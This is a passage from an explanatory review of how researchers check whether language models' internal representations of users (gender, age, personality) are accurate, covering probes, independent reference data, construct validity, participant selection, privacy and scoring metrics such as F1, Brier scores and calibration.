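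Chen's team found further evidence of this when they asked Llama 2 itself to complete the sentence about the user, choosing from the listed values. It was right 86% of the time for gender, 77% for socioeconomic status, 60% for age and 45% for education, well below the word-count classifier's scores. Some of the failures were evasions such as "not specified", and in one example the researchers found the right gender in the middle layers and saw the last two layers override it. But the probe and the word-count classifier had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled conversations, which taught them how these particular writers portray each group.

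### Control tasks

An older check tests whether the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag.

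A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% at identifying parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The researchers call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

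Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones, needs adapting for user attributes. If each conversation received a random gender label, no probe could beat chance on new conversations, and the comparison would be uninformative. The random labels would have to attach to something that recurs, such as the topic, so that all conversations about gardening were labelled "male" and all those about tax "female". High selectivity would still only rule out memorisation, because a probe that detected only the words "my wife" would also be highly selective.

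### Testing probes on cues they were not trained on

A probe gives stronger evidence when the clues in the test differ from those in its training data. One example comes from another published claim, that language models represent whether a statement is true. Researchers had trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on translations between Spanish and English, where the probes scored 0.97. Garg's floor, a classifier trained on the wording of the number statements, scored 0.49 on the translations, which is chance level, so that wording could not explain the probes' score.

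Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, made a similar leap with user attributes. They wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated that they were male or female, Black or White, rich or poor. The dialogues also mentioned people with different attributes from the user, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe had to learn whom each word described. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC exceeded 0.98 for all three attributes in three models with 14 to 24 billion parameters, and exceeded 0.92 in a model with 1 billion.

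Those scores are no better as evidence than the earlier ones, because the users had stated their attributes and a count of word pairs would probably detect "I'm poor" just as easily. Stronger evidence comes from applying the same probes to messages in which users gave only a name or an occupation. In Magistral, the probes predicted the most common gender for a first name with an AUC of 0.989. For occupations, the probes' gender readings correlated with the share of women in each job in the United States, at 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. A classifier trained only on the text of statements like "I'm a woman" could not learn from them that most plumbers are men, so the connection must come from the models.

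Census and labour statistics describe groups. If a female plumber mentions her job and the probe reads "male", the reading matches the statistics but is wrong about her. The correlation between the probe's readings and these statistics shows that the models have learned real associations between jobs and gender, but it does not show how often they are right about individual users.

An informal experiment tested which cues affect the probes' estimates by changing one feature of a message at a time. The experimenter rebuilt the probes of Chen's team on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and wrote 520 *minimal pairs*, each a message and a copy with one edit, such as a slang word, a typo or an emoji. Adding one emoji moved the gender estimate more than any other kind of edit, including an explicit statement about the user. It changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always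 from male to female. The pattern of effects was similar in three larger models from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families.

The size of these shifts depends on where the estimate starts. The probe gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man, which corresponds to a score of 2.75 before conversion to a probability. An emoji moved the score by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. From 2.75, a shift of 0.62 towards "female" lowers the probability only to 89%, so an emoji changes the prediction only in messages that were already closer to the boundary. "As a dad of three" and "as a mum of three" moved the score equally far in opposite directions, but because the starting estimate was strongly male, the first raised the probability to over 99% and the second lowered it only to about 50%.

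The probe scored the phrase "my husband and I" as 97% male, slightly higher than the neutral message. The experimenter doubts that this small difference would recur, but it could mean that the probe responds to the male word "husband" even though the word describes someone other than the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti included other people in their training dialogues to prevent this error.

In one case the experimenter also looked at the model's answer. For a question about how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, the probe read "male" at 88%. With an emoji added, it read "female" at 90%, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but shifted the activations back towards "male", the answer no longer had this change in focus. This suggests that the gender estimate affected the answer, though it is a single example. The experiment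 involved no real users, so it shows what changes the estimate but not whether people who use emojis are more often women.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

As with decoders, accuracy at reading an attribute does not guarantee success at steering. Chen's team steered Llama 2 towards one gender or the other for the user and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers was meant for which user. The reading probe for gender was more accurate than the control probe (0.94 against 0.91), but steering with it succeeded for only 80% of the questions, compared with 93% for the control probe.

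*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguishes three properties that a high probe score can conflate: whether information about a group is readable from the model's activations, whether it is faithful to how real groups differ, and whether the model uses it in its answers. The study tested these properties on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its reference was the Pew American Trends Panel, a series of surveys of US adults, which does not depend on a language model's idea of how people talk.

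Robbani compared 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 30 to 49. For every pair of groups with the same kinds of attributes, Robbani calculated the distance between their survey answers, averaged over up to 300 questions, and the distance between the model's activations after it read a short description of each group. If the model represents the groups faithfully, groups that answer very differently should also have activations that are far apart. Robbani measured this fidelity as the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

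The study computed this correlation at 1,089 places in the model, and the best of so many would score high partly by luck. Robbani therefore chose the best place using one part of the data and scored it on another. On that second part, the correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party and for those defined by education and income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race and religion.

Similar wording could also produce such a match, since descriptions like "some college" and "college graduate" resemble each other, and so do the opinions of the people they describe. The similarity between descriptions, measured with a small text encoder, correlated with the survey at 0.21 to 0.64. After removing the influence of wording, Robbani still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 at one fixed place in the model for five of the six combinations of attributes. The sixth, race and religion, had a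 correlation of 0.23, which was not statistically significant. A Qwen3 model showed the same general pattern, including the weak result for race and religion.

The model barely used this arrangement when it answered survey questions. Replacing the whole description of one group with that of another moved the predicted answers towards the second group's real answers by only about 0.004, against a total error of about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of the youngest adults and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the prediction moved by 1.7. Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's. This affected the answers most clearly for race and political ideology, where the internal arrangement was among the less faithful. The most faithful combinations showed no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

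These results need not conflict with the large steering effects in Chen's study. Robbani read the model's predictions from the probabilities of answer letters in a survey. Chen's team instead asked for open-ended advice on topics such as clothes and travel, and steered the activations at a strength they had chosen because it worked. Robbani's prompts also named the groups explicitly, so the study tests what a model has learned about groups rather than what it infers about a user from conversation. So far, the copying experiments have been run only on Mistral.

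Robbani ended with a probe that had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, which is enough to lower the average error but is almost no help in telling how one group differs from another. Trained on the activations at the fixed place, the probe predicted groups' survey answers with 21% to 31% less error than the model's own answers. But a baseline that ignored the group, and gave every group the average real answer of the other groups to the same question, did much better still. For age and party, the baseline's error was 0.133, against 0.211 for the best reading of the model. The probe was also very poor at ranking the groups on any single question, with average correlations between −0.05 and 0.07 where the survey's precision would have allowed more than 0.8.

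## Choosing a reference that is independent of the model

Robbani's survey data could show whether a model represents groups accurately, but checking its representation of one user requires a measurement of that user. The right measurement depends on the attribute. A birth certificate establishes a user's age, but only the user can report their mood.

| Reference | Suitable attributes | What it has authority over | How it fails |
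|---|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Age, nationality, registered address | Facts as an authority recorded them | An address may be out of date, and a legal category may differ from how the person identifies |
| Self-report | Gender identity, opinions, preferences, personality | What the person thinks, feels or identifies as | People misremember, flatter themselves, answer carelessly or let a chatbot answer |
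| Ratings by acquaintances | Visible traits, such as talkativeness | How the person comes across to others | Raters see the person in few settings, and liking someone colours every rating |
| Recorded behaviour | Habits, interests, choices | What the person did in the recorded setting | It misses other settings and motives, and people may behave differently when they know of the recording |
| Expert diagnosis | Medical and psychological conditions | Whether the person meets agreed criteria | Experts disagree and may base a judgement on a short meeting |
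| Repeated reports during the day | Passing moods, stress, tiredness | How the person felt at that moment | People skip prompts or tire of them, and being asked may change the mood |

Experience sampling asks people about their current state, usually through prompts on a phone. A questionnaire about the past month could not show whether a model was right that a user was upset on Tuesday evening.

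Two references for what looks like one attribute can give very different results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 people who also shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. These figures are compatible because someone who mainly wants entertainment can still have one companionable conversation. A researcher checking whether a model correctly represents a user as "seeking companionship" must first decide whether that means a motive or a behaviour.

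### Conditions of independence

An independent reference takes neither its value nor its errors from the model, its input or its output. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare a new test with an established diagnosis, and they judge such comparisons with a checklist called QUADAS-2. Its questions, as reproduced in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, carry over to user models with little change. They include whether the reference is likely to be correct, whether the people interpreting it knew the new test's result, whether the interval between the test and the reference was appropriate, and whether every patient received the same reference.

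A reference may not be independent if a similar model produced it. Researchers often have one language model label conversations and then score another model against those labels. If both models assume that a woman asking about carpentry is a man, the study counts their shared mistake as a success. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when one model graded others on questions with known answers. The grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer.

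Choosing a grader from another developer doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

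n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers also ran five smaller models with two styles of prompt each. The resulting ten judges had a ρ of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges. For the three leading models, ρ was 0.56 and n_eff was only 1.4. The formula describes how precisely the average vote is known, not how often the majority is right. The models judged responses rather than users, so their errors could be more or less correlated when they judge user attributes.

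Self-reports can also come from a model, if participants paste survey questions into a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions. In 55% of those, it supplied content for a question about the person, such as an attitude or a preference. That is roughly one submission in 180, too few to matter in most validation studies, although most of these people also used at least one other chatbot, which the histories did not cover. A small group of workers, 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

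The model's input may already contain the answer. If a user writes "I'm 34" and the model reports an age of 34, the match shows only that the model can retain a stated fact. That may be useful to know, but researchers should score these conversations separately from those where the model had to infer the age. Stated facts can be hard to find, because some chat services save facts about a user and add them to later conversations without showing them in the visible transcript.

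A less obvious way to lose independence is to derive the reference from the conversation itself. Suppose a user jokes about being "a hundred years old", and an annotator and the model both record an elderly person. They agree because the same sentence misled them both. Such labels can show whether a model interprets a text as people do, but not whether it is right about the writer.

A reference may not be independent of the model if the person providing it saw the model's guess first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this effect with 410 annotators, who marked the themes in excerpts from community discussions about subjects such as vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, some unaided and others after seeing labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but did make them more confident. Annotators adopted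 so many of the suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed. The language models appeared significantly more accurate when scored against the assisted labels than against the unaided ones.

In the study of Character.AI users, the human judgments may not have been independent of the model. GPT-4o classified the conversations from summaries that a Llama model had written, and three annotators then judged whether the classifications were accurate. They agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time, but the figure might have been lower if they had classified the conversations without seeing its answers.

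*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a collection of texts labelled with attributes of the speaker, avoided this by showing annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgement. An expert later re-examined a subset chosen for disagreements. Such a review can correct mistakes, but if it covers only cases where people and the model disagreed, it leaves their shared mistakes uncorrected. Corrections can then raise the model's score but never lower it, which is why the medical checklist includes giving everyone the same reference.

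**The reference describes a different time.** A tumour can spread between a scan and an operation, so *Determination of lymph node metastasis using quantitative ultrasound elastography*, a review of scans for thyroid cancer, allowed at most one month between the scan and the reference. For a model's representation of its user, the acceptable gap ranges from minutes for mood to years for country of birth.

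Collections of real chats often cover a much longer period than the accompanying survey. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 people's ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to January 2026, and surveyed each person once, after they had shared their data. The researchers were not testing models' representations of users, but anyone using these data to do so would need to adjust for age. A participant who was 25 when surveyed in late 2025 was 22 in the earliest chats. A model that placed them in the 18–24 group at that time would have been right, but would be scored as wrong against the survey.

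### Traits without a single true value

A reference can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. Extraversion, unlike age, is not a fact that anyone can look up. The word summarizes a tendency to seek company, talk readily and take the lead, which a person may show in some situations and not others. A questionnaire, a friend's rating and a count of phone calls each capture part of it.

Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a *construct*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to show in their test performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that attribute. The question of construct validity arises whenever no available standard fully defines what a researcher wants to measure.

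Their example of a doubtful standard is a psychiatrist's opinion. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who count the dots in a test drawing are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a blotter on the desk. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the test and the rating agree, they probably measure something in common, but there is not yet a reason to treat either as the standard for the other.

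Cronbach and Meehl propose testing many predictions drawn from a *nomological network*, the laws that connect a construct with other constructs and with things people can observe. They illustrate this with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Scores on the test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, 0.45 with how tense their fellow students consider them, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. If the test instead measured academic ambition, which would also make students sweat at the news, its scores should also be related to social class and career aims, but they are not. Although no single correlation proves that the test measures anxiety, together the results leave few other explanations.

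A user model's estimate of extraversion should agree with questionnaires and friends' ratings, and it should also predict behaviour such as how often the person goes out. If it agrees poorly with a questionnaire, either one may be inaccurate, or the two may measure different traits. We can't determine which from a single comparison.

The original standard may turn out to be the worse measure. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent, and their readings fitted better with other physical laws, so people now trust them over touch when the two disagree. In principle, a user model could prove to be a better measure than a personality questionnaire in the same way. The evidence would have to be that it predicts other facts about people better than the questionnaire does,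 not just that the two disagree.

Researchers also need to agree on what the construct includes. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one person takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it is not. Many attributes in user-model studies, such as "expertise" or "good intentions", have this problem, and a study should define them before choosing a reference.

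### A matrix of two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske devised the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to lay out part of this evidence. It contains the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. The smallest version has two traits and two methods. The figures below come from 124 first-year clinical psychology students who rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. Each student's teammate score is the median of the three ratings that teammates gave that student.

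| | Teammates: assertive | Teammates: cheerful | Self: assertive | Self: cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates: assertive | (0.82) | | | |
| Teammates: cheerful | 0.37 | (0.76) | | |
| Self: assertive | **0.46** | 0.36 | – | |
| Self: cheerful | 0.09 | **0.24** | 0.23 | – |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which were not available for the self-ratings. The bold figures show how well the two methods agree on the same trait. Campbell and Fiske compare them with the rest of the table in four steps:

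1. The bold figures should be clearly above zero. Both are, although 0.24 is small.
2. Each should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.36 and 0.09. Assertiveness passes with 0.46. Cheerfulness fails, because students who considered themselves assertive were more likely to strike their teammates as cheerful (0.36) than students who considered themselves cheerful were (0.24).
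3. Each should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.37 and 0.23. Assertiveness passes again. Cheerfulness fails against the teammates' 0.37, so their ratings of cheerfulness had more in common with their own ratings of assertiveness than with the students' view of their cheerfulness.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. Testing this requires at least three traits.

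A researcher who measured only cheerfulness would have found a modest but real correlation of 0.24 and might have called the ratings valid. The other correlations show that this agreement was not specific to cheerfulness. The teammates distinguished the two traits to some extent, since their ratings of them correlated at only 0.37, well below the reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.76. To test a user model, a researcher can replace the teammates' ratings with the model's read-outs and keep the self-ratings as the second method. Campbell and Fiske considered these data typical of the best that personality ratings could offer at the time, so a user model that fails some of the comparisons may be no worse than a human rater.

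The same data also illustrate the problem with showing raters each other's work. A third set of ratings came from the assessment staff, who had seen the other two sets before making their own. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.46 for teammate and self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske thought the earlier ratings probably had little influence on the staff, who had so much other evidence, but they based their main conclusions on the teammate and self-ratings, which were entirely separate.

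### Doing without an outside reference

Researchers may want to drop references and instead test whether a model's picture of the user is coherent, because every reference is imperfect and some are no better than the picture they check. Another, more practical reason is that public collections of chats such as WildChat and LMSYS are anonymous, so nobody can ask the users about themselves. Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist L. L. Thurstone making a similar argument about tests of mental ability. He said the available judges could not rate such abilities reliably, so researchers had to rely on the tests' internal consistency.

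*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for *user simulators*, language models instructed to act as a particular person. The simulator describes its character by answering 18 personality questions, five times in shuffled order. It then chooses what the character would do in 30 everyday situations, where each option has a fixed score. It also writes free answers to 18 further questions, which another language model scores. All three methods measure the same six traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and emotional volatility. Consistency is the correlation between the self-description and the behaviour.

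Unusually, the researchers also compared the results with outside personality scores for 75 well-known people and fictional characters, taken from votes on a public website, the Personality Database. They built each character from five kinds of material and tested four language models. The ranges below cover the four models.

| What the simulator was given | Behaviour compared with its own self-description | Behaviour compared with the votes |
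|---|---|---|
| Name and personality scores | 0.89–0.93 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Name only | 0.83–0.88 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Encyclopaedia text, name removed | 0.79–0.84 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Description written from quotations, name removed | 0.79–0.82 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Quotations, name removed | 0.65–0.78 | 0.47–0.55 |

In the top row, the simulators had already received the scores they were tested against. In the other rows, consistency is well above agreement with the votes. The self-description was also a much poorer guide than its consistency suggests. It correlated 0.95 with the votes when the simulator had received the scores, but only about 0.30 when the simulator worked from quotations. Simulating an ordinary user is more like working from quotations, because the model has only the conversation.

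Part of the gap comes from the votes, which measure broader traits than the six in the test. A score could also be based on as few as five votes. Their independence is uncertain where the simulator knew the name, because the language models may have read the website or similar discussions during training. The rest of the gap comes from the consistency score, since one model produced both the self-description and the behaviour. A model that mistakes a shy user for an outgoing one can describe the character as outgoing, choose the party in every scenario and score perfectly.

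The researchers applied Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to their three methods, and 63% to 75% of the tests passed all the criteria they used. The agreement therefore probably doesn't come only from a general response style. But the methods are still not independent, because the same model gave the answers in all three.

Consistency was useful for comparing ways of building a simulator. It ranked the five kinds of material in the same order as the votes did, with two nearly tied. The link was weaker for individual characters. More consistent simulations tended to match the votes better, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the researchers used different methods for the two comparisons and left out the simulations given a name. A simulation's consistency is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy.

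High consistency can even be a warning sign, because real people are less uniform than simplified characters. Condensing a conversation into a profile usually made the simulators more consistent, and the researchers note that this could be because the profile drops individual details and leaves a simpler character that is easier to play. They conclude that their measure "does not establish human fidelity", and suggest taking the self-description from the human user where possible, which would turn the consistency test into a comparison with an independent reference.

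### Who ends up in the data

An outside reference requires people who will share both their conversations and facts about themselves, and these people are not typical users. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 80% of people were willing to donate data, but only a third of those, or roughly 27% of everyone asked, completed the process. People who trusted the researchers were more likely to be willing to donate and to complete the process.

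The Character.AI study shows how donors can differ from non-donors. Of the 1,131 people who completed the survey, 237 (21%) also donated chats, for a bonus of $20. With other characteristics held constant, single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating. Donors had also used the service for longer, were more willing to tell chatbots personal things and reported lower well-being. The paper's text describes donors as using chatbots more intensively than non-donors, but its regression table shows less intensive use.

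The difference in openness between donors and other users matters most for validating user models. People who readily disclose personal things probably give a model more information about themselves, so it is likely to be more accurate for donors than for users in general. Donors also chose which conversations to share and could remove passages. If they removed the most revealing ones, a model that read only the donated version would have less information than the chatbot did, which would lower its measured accuracy. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes.

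Recruitment rules narrow the group further. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Of their 300 participants, 61% were men, 63% were under 35 and 30% paid for ChatGPT. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) notes that chat logs leave out people who rarely or never use chatbots, and suggests giving more weight to data from infrequent users. This weighting helps only if the data include enough infrequent users.

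Selection is sometimes weaker than this. Sehgal and colleagues asked people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to donate their Prolific records too, and those who refused used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. But both groups had already donated once, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who never donate.

The type of data researchers request also affects who takes part. *Donate or Create?* (2025) compared asking people for real social media posts that expressed a given emotion with asking them to write new ones. Far more people declined to share real posts, often citing privacy, and those asked for joyful posts were more likely to finish than those asked for other emotions. People who completed the writing task were older and less often students. Invented posts avoid much of the privacy problem, but they have the same weakness as synthetic conversations,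 because the writer is trying to make the attribute visible.

### The privacy cost of good labels

People have reason to hesitate. Among the Character.AI conversations with high self-disclosure, 18% concerned suicidal thoughts and 17.5% concerned substance use. A validation dataset links such conversations to the person's age, gender or diagnosis, so it is more revealing than either part alone and makes the person easier to identify.

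Karnam and colleagues obtained the chats they studied through the right of access under EU data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They did not collect the file containing names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses, but acknowledge that the conversations may still identify people. They keep the data on secure servers and will delete it within three years of the project's end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let participants remove sensitive passages on their own computers before sending their data, and published only paraphrases.

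These protections make the research harder to check. Other researchers can't rescore a user model on data that have been deleted or that never leave one university's servers. The more independent references also tend to be more intrusive. An identity document reveals more than a ticked age box, and a friend who rates the user learns about the study. Researchers can limit the intrusion by collecting only the attributes they intend to test, and by recording an age group instead of a date of birth when the model's estimate is no more precise than that.

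Using existing anonymous chats avoids collecting new labels but raises a question of consent. Zhang, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the people in WildChat and LMSYS did not provide their conversations for psychological assessment. The researchers therefore published only aggregate results, and they warn against using such profiles to make decisions about individuals.

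## Scoring the match between inference and reference

Once researchers have a reference value for each user, they must choose how to score the model's inferences against it. Different scores can lead to opposite conclusions, as in the 2024 post *Language Models Model Us*. The post's results are dated because it tested GPT-3.5, which one of its authors has since called ancient. That author expects newer models to do much better.

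The researchers used essays written in 2012 for profiles on the dating site OKCupid, which also listed each person's age, gender and other attributes. They gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words by each person and asked, for example, whether the author was male or female. Most experiments covered 300 profiles. Accuracy on gender was 90%, and it fell only to 88% when the researchers left out essays with words that revealed the writer's gender. GPT-3.5 might have seen the profiles in training, so the researchers also tested it on student essays that were too recent for that. Accuracy on gender was then 80%. The lower figure may mean that GPT-3.5 had memorized some profiles, or only that students writing on a set topic reveal less about themselves.

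### Accuracy and the base rate

*Accuracy* is the simplest score:

accuracy = correct inferences / all inferences

It means little without the *base rate*, the share of the population that has a given attribute value. If 93% of people are straight, a program that answers "straight" every time is 93% accurate without reading a word. To compare attributes with different base rates, we can work out what share of this baseline's errors the model avoids:

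share of errors removed = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5's accuracy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 72% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 55% |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 53% |
| Age (up to 30, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% | 27% |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% | None |

GPT-3.5's accuracy was almost the same for age and sexuality, but it beat the baseline by 13 percentage points on age and fell 26 points short on sexuality. A baseline should describe the people in the test. The researchers took the shares for sexuality from Gallup's figures for the general population, and users of a dating site may differ, so the exact shortfall is uncertain. Even so, answering "straight" every time would have beaten GPT-3.5 unless fewer than about two-thirds of the writers were straight.

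### Recall, precision and F1

A model that is less accurate than the baseline may still have learned something about its users. Suppose 93 of 100 writers are straight and 7 are gay or bisexual. A baseline that calls everyone straight is 93% accurate but finds none of the gay or bisexual writers. A model that correctly identifies 62 of the 93 straight writers and 5 of the 7 gay or bisexual writers is 67% accurate.

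Three measures describe how well a model identifies each group:

recall = members correctly identified / all members of the group

precision = members correctly identified / everyone the model puts in the group

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Calls everyone straight | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 67% |
| Recall, straight writers | 100% | 67% |
| Recall, gay or bisexual writers | 0% | 71% |
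| Average recall | 50% | 69% |
| Precision, gay or bisexual writers | – | 14% |
| Average F1 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model scores clearly higher than the alternative on average recall, also called macro recall, but the two score about the same on average F1. This is because F1 includes precision, and the model is wrong about 31 of the 36 people it calls gay or bisexual.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, recommends macro recall for researchers who want every group to count equally. Macro recall doesn't change when a group becomes larger or smaller, as long as the model identifies the same share of its members. A program that gives everyone the same answer always scores 1/n, where n is the number of groups. Precision and F1 do change with group sizes, so researchers can't directly compare F1 scores from two populations. Opitz also found that researchers use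 the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the groups' F1 scores, as in the table, and the other computes a single F1 from average precision and average recall. The two scores can differ by as much as 0.5, so researchers need to state which formula they used.

An average score can also hide a difference between groups. The dashboard in Chen and colleagues' study was right more often for men than for women.

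### Rare attributes

Low precision becomes a serious problem when an attribute is rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's 10,000 users are under 18, and a read-out flags 90% of these minors and correctly clears 95% of adults. Medical researchers call the 90% *sensitivity* (the recall for minors) and the 95% *specificity* (the recall for adults).

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
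| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people flagged, 490 are adults, so the read-out is wrong about 73% of the people it flags. There are 49 times as many adults as minors, and a small share of a large group can outnumber most of a small one. In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c,

precision = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

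If 20% of users were minors, the same read-out would have a precision of 82%. A validation study with equal numbers of minors and adults would report 95%, which is a poor estimate of its precision on a service where minors are rare.

Raising the threshold for flagging a user usually increases precision but lowers recall. *Language Models Model Us* therefore also used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. Ranking users at random gives an area close to the attribute's base rate, so an area of 0.30 would be poor for gender but good for an attribute that 2% of people have.

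### Scoring probabilities

All these measures treat a guess made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. The *Brier score* takes the probabilities into account. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For an attribute with two values, it is

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to one of the values, and y is 1 if the user has that value and 0 if not. This version of the score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Another version adds up the squared differences for every possible value and runs from 0 to 2. For a two-valued attribute, it is exactly twice the first version. *Language Models Model Us* used the 0-to-2 version, in which a model that gives both values 50% gets a score of 0.50.

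The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a forecaster expects the best score from a proper rule by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For the Brier score this follows from a little algebra. If the true probability is q and the model states p, its expected score on the 0-to-1 scale is

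q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

Overconfidence explains why GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on accuracy for age (66% against 53%) but had a slightly worse Brier score (0.53 against 0.50). Suppose a model is right 66% of the time but always gives its guess a probability of 86%. On the 0-to-2 scale, it scores 2 × (0.66 × 0.34 + 0.20²) = 0.53. If it gave the same guesses a probability of 66%, it would score 0.45 and beat the baseline. GPT-3.5's probabilities varied from person to person, but a score above 0.50 with 66% accuracy still points to overconfidence. Its guesses about age were informative, but its probabilities can't be taken at face value.

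The researchers preferred the Brier score to cross-entropy, the usual score in machine learning, because cross-entropy becomes infinite if a model gives even one wrong answer with 100% probability. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave such answers.

Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-choice questions, counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. It would also inflate a model's score on user attributes if the model declined to guess the gender of anyone whose messages were ambiguous.

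### Calibration

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing is true. Among the inferences that a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual check is to group inferences by confidence, as in this invented example with 400 users:

| Stated confidence | Users | Correct inferences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
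| 80% | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| 95% | 200 | 156 | 78% |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of users in each row:

0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.50 × 0.17 = 0.125

Subtracting overall accuracy (75%) from average confidence (82.5%) gives only 0.075, because the model's underconfidence in the top row cancels some of its overconfidence elsewhere.

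If the attribute has two values, this model's Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.204. Replacing its stated confidence with the shares in the last column lowers the score to 0.186 without changing any guesses. But stating 75% confidence every time would score 0.188, which is almost as good, so even the corrected confidence hardly helps to tell the model's right guesses from its wrong ones. In practice, researchers should work out such a correction on one set of users and test it on another.

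Good calibration doesn't require any knowledge of individuals. If half of all users are men, a model that gives every user a 50% chance of being a man is perfectly calibrated.

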